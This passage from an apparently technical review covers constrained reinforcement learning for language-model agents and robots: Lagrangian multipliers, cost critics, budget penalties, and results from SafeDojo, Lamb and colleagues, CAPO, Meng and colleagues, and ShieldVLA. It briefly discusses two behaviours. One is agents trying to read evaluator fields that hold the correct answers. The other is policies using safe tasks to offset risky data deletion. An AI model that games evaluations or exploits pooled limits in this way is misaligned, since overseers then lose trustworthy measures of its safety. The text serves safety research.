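*SafeDojo* uses a cost that resists this dilution. Its safety model predicts the probability that a robot arm touches an obstacle at each step, and the episode's cost is the average of the 16 highest probabilities, so adding safe steps can't lower it. But if contact is certain at one step and there is no risk at any other, the cost is 1/16, or about 0.06, well within the limit of 0.2. That may be acceptable for a light touch, but a language-model agent can delete a database with one command. For an agent with such tools, the highest predicted risk in the episode would be a better cost than an average.

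### Too few violations to learn from

Rare harm provides very little information for updating the multiplier. If a policy causes harm in 1% of episodes, 28% of 128-episode batches contain no harm. If it causes harm in 0.1% of episodes, 88% of batches contain none.

Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is 1%. Although the policy's rate is ten times the limit, λ falls after more than a quarter of the batches. It still rises on average, but slowly, because the average excess is only 0.009. With a step size of 0.05, λ takes about 2,200 updates to climb from 0 to 1. Training runs for language-model agents can be much shorter, and after 120 updates λ would be about 0.05.

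A step size 20 times larger would bring λ to 1 in about 110 updates, and a higher starting value would also help. Neither change gives the policy more examples of harm. If 1% of episodes are harmful, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain a harmful one. If 0.1% are harmful, only 0.8% of groups do. In the remaining groups, all the attempts have the same cost, so their cost advantages are zero and λ has no effect.

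A cost critic can help here because it can learn from near misses. If the agent writes the faulty script but checks it before running it, the episode's cost is zero. An accurate critic still gives turn 4 a residual of +0.7 and the check a residual of −0.8, whereas GRPO treats that episode like any other with zero cost. But the critic must first learn to recognize dangerous scripts, and it has only the same small number of harmful episodes to learn from.

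Confirming that a policy meets a strict limit also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without any harm. At 128 episodes per batch, that is more than 23 batches, and the policy changes after each one.

One remedy is to collect harmful examples deliberately. *SafeDojo* trains its simulator and safety model on 750 episodes with collisions and 750 without for each group of tasks, then trains the policy inside the simulator. Developers of language-model agents could similarly collect episodes in isolated copies of real systems, using tasks that make mistakes likely. But the harm rate on unusually dangerous tasks will differ from the rate users experience, so the designer has to choose the limit for that mix of tasks.

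### Easy tasks can pay for dangerous ones

A limit on average cost applies to the average over all tasks. Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks only read data and never cause harm, while the other 10% can delete data, and 9% of those cause harm. The overall harm rate is 0.9%, which meets a limit of 1%. λ then falls, and the harm rate on the deletion tasks can rise to 10% before the limit has any effect.

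Training favors this use of the allowance because a single λ gives harm the same weight in every task, so the policy learns to take risks where they earn the most reward. If careless deletion saves many turns, most of the allowance will go to the deletion tasks.

The direct solution is to give each type of task its own limit and multiplier, but this makes the shortage of data worse. If a batch of 128 episodes covers ten equally common types, each type gets about 13 episodes. If 1% of a type's episodes are harmful, 88% of batches will contain no harmful episodes of that type. The full batch would lack harmful episodes equally often if the overall harm rate were 0.1%.

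### A learned price for each budget

Lamb and colleagues (October 2026) tested separate multipliers on agents with limited resources. They wanted a single policy to handle many budgets, and saw that a limit pooled across budgets could let it exceed small budgets and compensate by staying within large ones. They therefore gave each training budget its own learned multiplier and its own constraint, which allowed at most 5% of episodes at that budget to exceed it.

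The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent carries out everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that controls simulated apps. In BabyAI, it uses text descriptions to move through a grid and handle objects. The AppWorld budgets limited turns, app calls or generated tokens, and the BabyAI budgets limited turns. Each combination of model, environment and resource had its own policy, which made eight experiments with six training budgets each. In one experiment, the 9-billion-parameter model trained with budgets ranging from 10 to 29 turns.

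The agent could see how much of its budget remained after every turn, but that alone wasn't enough for it to finish most tasks within budget. With 36 turns available in AppWorld, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model finished only 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller one finished 19%.

The main measure was the share of tasks that the agent solved within budget. For every budget, the researchers calculated how far each method fell below the best one, then averaged these gaps over budgets and experiments. The table shows eight of the ten methods:

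| treatment of overspending in training | mean gap to the best method | within 2 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| learned price plus a penalty for the size of the overspend | 2.92 points | 38.8% |
| no reward for an episode that overspends | 3.33 | 39.8% |
| linear penalty on all spending, from the first action | 3.75 | 39.3% |
| smooth penalty that grows beyond the budget | 3.82 | 36.9% |
| fixed score of −1 for overspending | 6.00 | 26.0% |
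| learned price alone | 7.46 | 26.0% |
| cutting the episode off at the budget | 7.56 | 20.5% |
| linear penalty for the size of the overspend alone | 14.01 | 6.5% |

The learned multiplier penalty did well only when combined with the size penalty. Alone, it did worse than simply withholding the reward, which needs no multiplier, and the size penalty alone did worst. The two complement each other because the multiplier penalty cancels out when every attempt in a group exceeds the limit, while the size penalty still favors the attempts that exceed it least.

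The 0.41-point gap between the top two methods is too small to matter. Most comparisons used a single training run, and when Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the methods with new random seeds, the results for the linear size penalty varied by around ten points at intermediate budgets. The evidence supports combining the two penalties over using either alone, but it doesn't show that a multiplier is better than denying the reward.

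The ranking of methods also depends on the goal. A fixed score of −1 for overspending generally produced the highest share of episodes within budget, but it led to fewer successful answers. Stopping an episode at its cost limit worked well in the robot benchmarks but was among the weaker methods here, perhaps because the training data never included what happened after the model overspent.

### How did the learned prices behave?

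The price of overspending at budget b follows the ordinary rule with a cap:

$$\Lambda_b \leftarrow \min\bigl(\Lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \Lambda_b + \eta\,(\hat p_b - 0.05))\bigr)$$

Here $\hat p_b$ is the fraction of episodes with budget $b$ in the latest batch that exceeded that budget. All multipliers start at 0. The step size η is 0.06 for the larger model and 0.24 for the smaller one. The learned multipliers are capped at 1 when used alone and at 0.5 when the size penalty is also present. With these caps, a successful episode that exceeds its budget never scores below a failed one that stays within budget.

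These settings make a multiplier rise much faster than it falls. For the larger model, a multiplier rises by 0.057 per update if every episode exceeds its budget, but falls by only 0.003 if none does. A multiplier at the cap of 1 would need 333 updates with no episodes over budget to return to 0, and training lasted only 120. This asymmetry comes from the low limit, so it would be far more extreme for a constraint on harm. With a limit of 0.1%, a multiplier could rise up to 999 times as fast as it falls.

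The estimates used to update the multipliers were also noisy. Each batch for the larger model contained eight groups of eight episodes, and the groups were divided at random among six budgets. Any one budget was missing from about 23% of batches and often got only one group, in which all eight episodes were attempts at the same task. If that task was hard, the multiplier rose even if the model rarely exceeded the budget on other tasks. Lamb and colleagues didn't smooth the estimates across batches. They also published no curves of the multipliers, so we don't know whether the multipliers oscillated or stayed at the cap.

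Once a learned multiplier reaches its cap, it acts as a fixed penalty, and the policy can keep exceeding its budget more often than the 5% limit allows. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. Their limits still pool all tasks that share a budget, so rare overruns on easy tasks can offset frequent ones on hard tasks.

The trained agents did learn to manage their resources. In AppWorld, an agent can save turns by making several app calls in one block of code. When trained on task reward alone, the larger model made about one call per turn whatever its budget. Under three of the budget-aware rewards, it made about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The stronger methods also kept much of their advantage on budgets not used in training, on harder AppWorld tasks and on a separate personal-assistant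 benchmark.

All of this concerns resource use, which is much easier to constrain than harm. Every episode uses some of the budget, a program can measure the amount exactly, and the agent can see what remains. An external program can also stop the agent before it exceeds the budget. Harm usually has none of these properties. The AppWorld instructions told agents not to create, change or delete data unnecessarily, but the experiments had no separate cost for doing so.

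### Fixed penalties in published agent training

Lamb and colleagues also describe how two Chinese model developers control spending with a fixed penalty. Kimi K3's developers trained a separate expert for each level of effort, using a penalty that jumps at the limit, and then trained one model to imitate the experts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers used a penalty that grows linearly with spending.

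In the comparison, the −1 score adapted from Kimi K3 had a mean gap of 6.00 points, and the linear penalty adapted from DeepSeek had a gap of 3.75. These figures don't measure the companies' own training, which used other models and tasks. Still, a fixed penalty is a sensible way to limit spending, since a developer can adjust it after a trial run and a moderate overspend does little damage.

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAPO* that fixed penalties are less suitable when an agent has several requirements, such as limits on tool use, prompt length and policy violations. Correcting one violation can cause another, so they use a multiplier for each requirement. Their method searches for a better system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before each task, without changing the agent's weights. In each round, a language model rewrites the most promising prompts.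 Its instructions include the current multipliers to show which requirements matter most.

The tests covered two models in each of three domains from a benchmark for tool-using agents. A version of the method met every threshold in all six cases, while each alternative prompt search, with fixed weights or none, did so in at most one. Training the agent itself with fixed penalties also failed to meet the thresholds across domains. Because that comparison changes both the penalties and what is trained, it is only indirect evidence for using multipliers in agent training.

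The method can also measure each requirement on its own set of inputs, so a safety test can use risky requests without thousands of harmless tasks lowering the average. Dong and colleagues add that prompt optimization doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions.

### A limit on unsupported claims

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to limiting harmful behavior. Its agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, answers questions by searching a set of passages, reading them, checking claims against them and citing evidence for its final answer. Episodes average six or seven actions and are capped at 16.

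Training has two cost limits, each with its own multiplier. One keeps the average cost of unsupported claims in the final answer to 0.08. The other keeps attempts to read fields reserved for the evaluator, which hold information such as the correct answers, to 0.01. Both multipliers start at 0, with a step size of 0.05 and a cap of 10. The training signal for each action is

$$\hat A = \hat\Delta - \sum_{j=1}^{2}\lambda_j\,(G_j - v_j)$$

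where $\hat\Delta$ is the action's estimated contribution to the final score, $G_j$ is the cost incurred from that action to the end of the episode, and $v_j$ is a prediction of that cost from the history. The predictions come from a separate output for each cost, so the method does use cost critics. This is turn-level credit with κ = 1. In the server example, it would give turns 1 to 4 a cost advantage of 0.9 and turns 5 to 9 an advantage of 0.2.

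Assigning credit for the final score is more elaborate. For a sample of decisions, the program restores the tools to their state before the decision and runs both the chosen action and an alternative. The same frozen policy then finishes each episode, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the decision mattered. For decisions it doesn't replay, the program uses a learned prediction.

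Meng and colleagues switched this replay credit and the cost limits on and off to separate their effects, with eight random seeds per setting. The table shows results on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. An answer counts as correct only if its list of supporting evidence is also complete.

| replay credit | cost limits | correct with complete evidence | unsupported claims |
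|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 30.1% | 17.3% |
| on | off | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| off | on | 31.0% | 9.6% |
| on | on | 36.8% | 6.3% |

The limits cut the rate of unsupported claims by nearly 8 percentage points, with or without replay credit, and without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence that an adjustable multiplier can control a cost that depends on the content of an agent's answers. The rate fell below 8% only when the limits were combined with replay credit. The table reports unsupported claims as a share of all claims on test questions, which may not be exactly the cost that training limited.

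Human raters saw a similar benefit from replay credit. They found unsupported material in 12.2% of outputs with limits alone and 7.7% with the full method. Both methods still depend on the training verifier. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the full method's rate of unsupported claims rose from 6.3% to 11.0%.

Unsupported claims are still a fairly easy cost to control. They are common, so each batch of 512 episodes contains many examples, and they appear in the final answer, only a few actions after the searches that led to them. Reading the evaluator's fields is closer to a harmful tool call because it is forbidden and should be very rare, but Meng and colleagues report no results for that limit. So none of these language-agent experiments shows a multiplier reducing destructive or unauthorized tool calls.

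Replay could also help identify which action caused such harm. In the server example, a program could restore the state before turn 4, let the agent write a different script and compare the costs of the two endings. Meng and colleagues use replay only for the score. It roughly doubled the computation compared with the same amount of ordinary training, and it requires an exact copy of the tools, which is difficult to make for live services. When harm is rare, most pairs of endings would have the same cost, so comparing them would provide no information.

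### Robots and the objection to a penalty everywhere

The most direct evidence on physical harm comes from robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. SafeVLA applies PPO-Lagrangian to these models. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, used it as a baseline for their own method on five tasks, with 200 test episodes per task. Each cell shows the share of episodes that reached the goal without any violation, followed by the average cost per episode:

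| task | no safety method | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple car avoiding obstacles | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 |
| wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
| household navigation | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| household object fetching | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
| robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |

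SafeVLA, which uses PPO-Lagrangian, cut constraint costs by 34% to 94% even when a competing paper ran it as a baseline, so the method does carry over to large pretrained models. But in at least 41% of episodes on every task, the robot still violated a constraint or failed to reach the goal.

Tayal and Nambi object that a Lagrangian penalty couples reward and cost in every state. When the multiplier λ rises because of collisions near a table, a robot also becomes more cautious in open space. They add that the multiplier can oscillate and is sensitive to its settings, and that the limit applies only to average cost.

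Their alternative is a safety critic that estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The critic learns

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

An ordinary cost critic sums future costs, whereas the minimum here tracks the worst future margin. If Q is above a small threshold, the policy update uses only reward. Otherwise it uses only the safety critic and pushes the policy towards actions with a higher Q.

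In the server example, this critic would locate the danger at a different turn than an ordinary cost critic would. An ideal critic of this kind would allow turn 4, when the agent writes the faulty script, because the agent can still check the script and fix it. It would flag turn 9, the last point at which the agent could avoid the harm. That seems well suited to irreversible tool calls, but Tayal and Nambi tested the critic only on robots.

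The method still uses a multiplier, a coefficient β that sets the strength of the safety update. β rises and falls with the average cost per episode, as λ does in PPO-Lagrangian. The important difference is that β has no direct effect in states that the critic classifies as safe.

Tayal and Nambi tested the gate's effect separately on the wheeled robot. They kept the same safety critic but used it to apply a penalty in every state, with an adjustable multiplier. The success rate fell from 54% to 33%, while the average cost rose only from 6.90 to 7.80. SafeVLA's cost on this task was 14.6, so nearly 90% of the improvement in cost remained without the gate. The new critic and its training signal probably account for most of the added safety, while the gate mainly preserved task performance. These results therefore support the objection to coupling well for reward but much less for safety, at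 least on this one task.

The average reduction in safety cost compared with SafeVLA is also smaller than the 57% in the abstract, since the reductions on the five tasks average 47%. The abstract's figure for the average gain in success, 13 percentage points, does match the results.

ShieldVLA gets its safety margins from a vision-language model that rates each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A simple calibration step then fits the ratings to labels that record only whether anything unsafe happened during the episode. An agent developer could similarly have a model rate the risk of every tool call and calibrate the ratings against labels for whole episodes, which would provide a signal even when no harm occurs.

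Graded ratings don't always make the policy safer, though. Replacing them with a plain collision signal reduced the wheeled robot's cost from 6.90 to 2.80, but also reduced its success rate from 54% to 31%. On household navigation, the graded ratings were better on both measures.

The safety critic learns from stored experience as well as the latest episodes, so it can reuse the few unsafe events collected so far. It still needs enough experience near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and Tayal and Nambi concede that this is hard to ensure when unsafe events are very rare.
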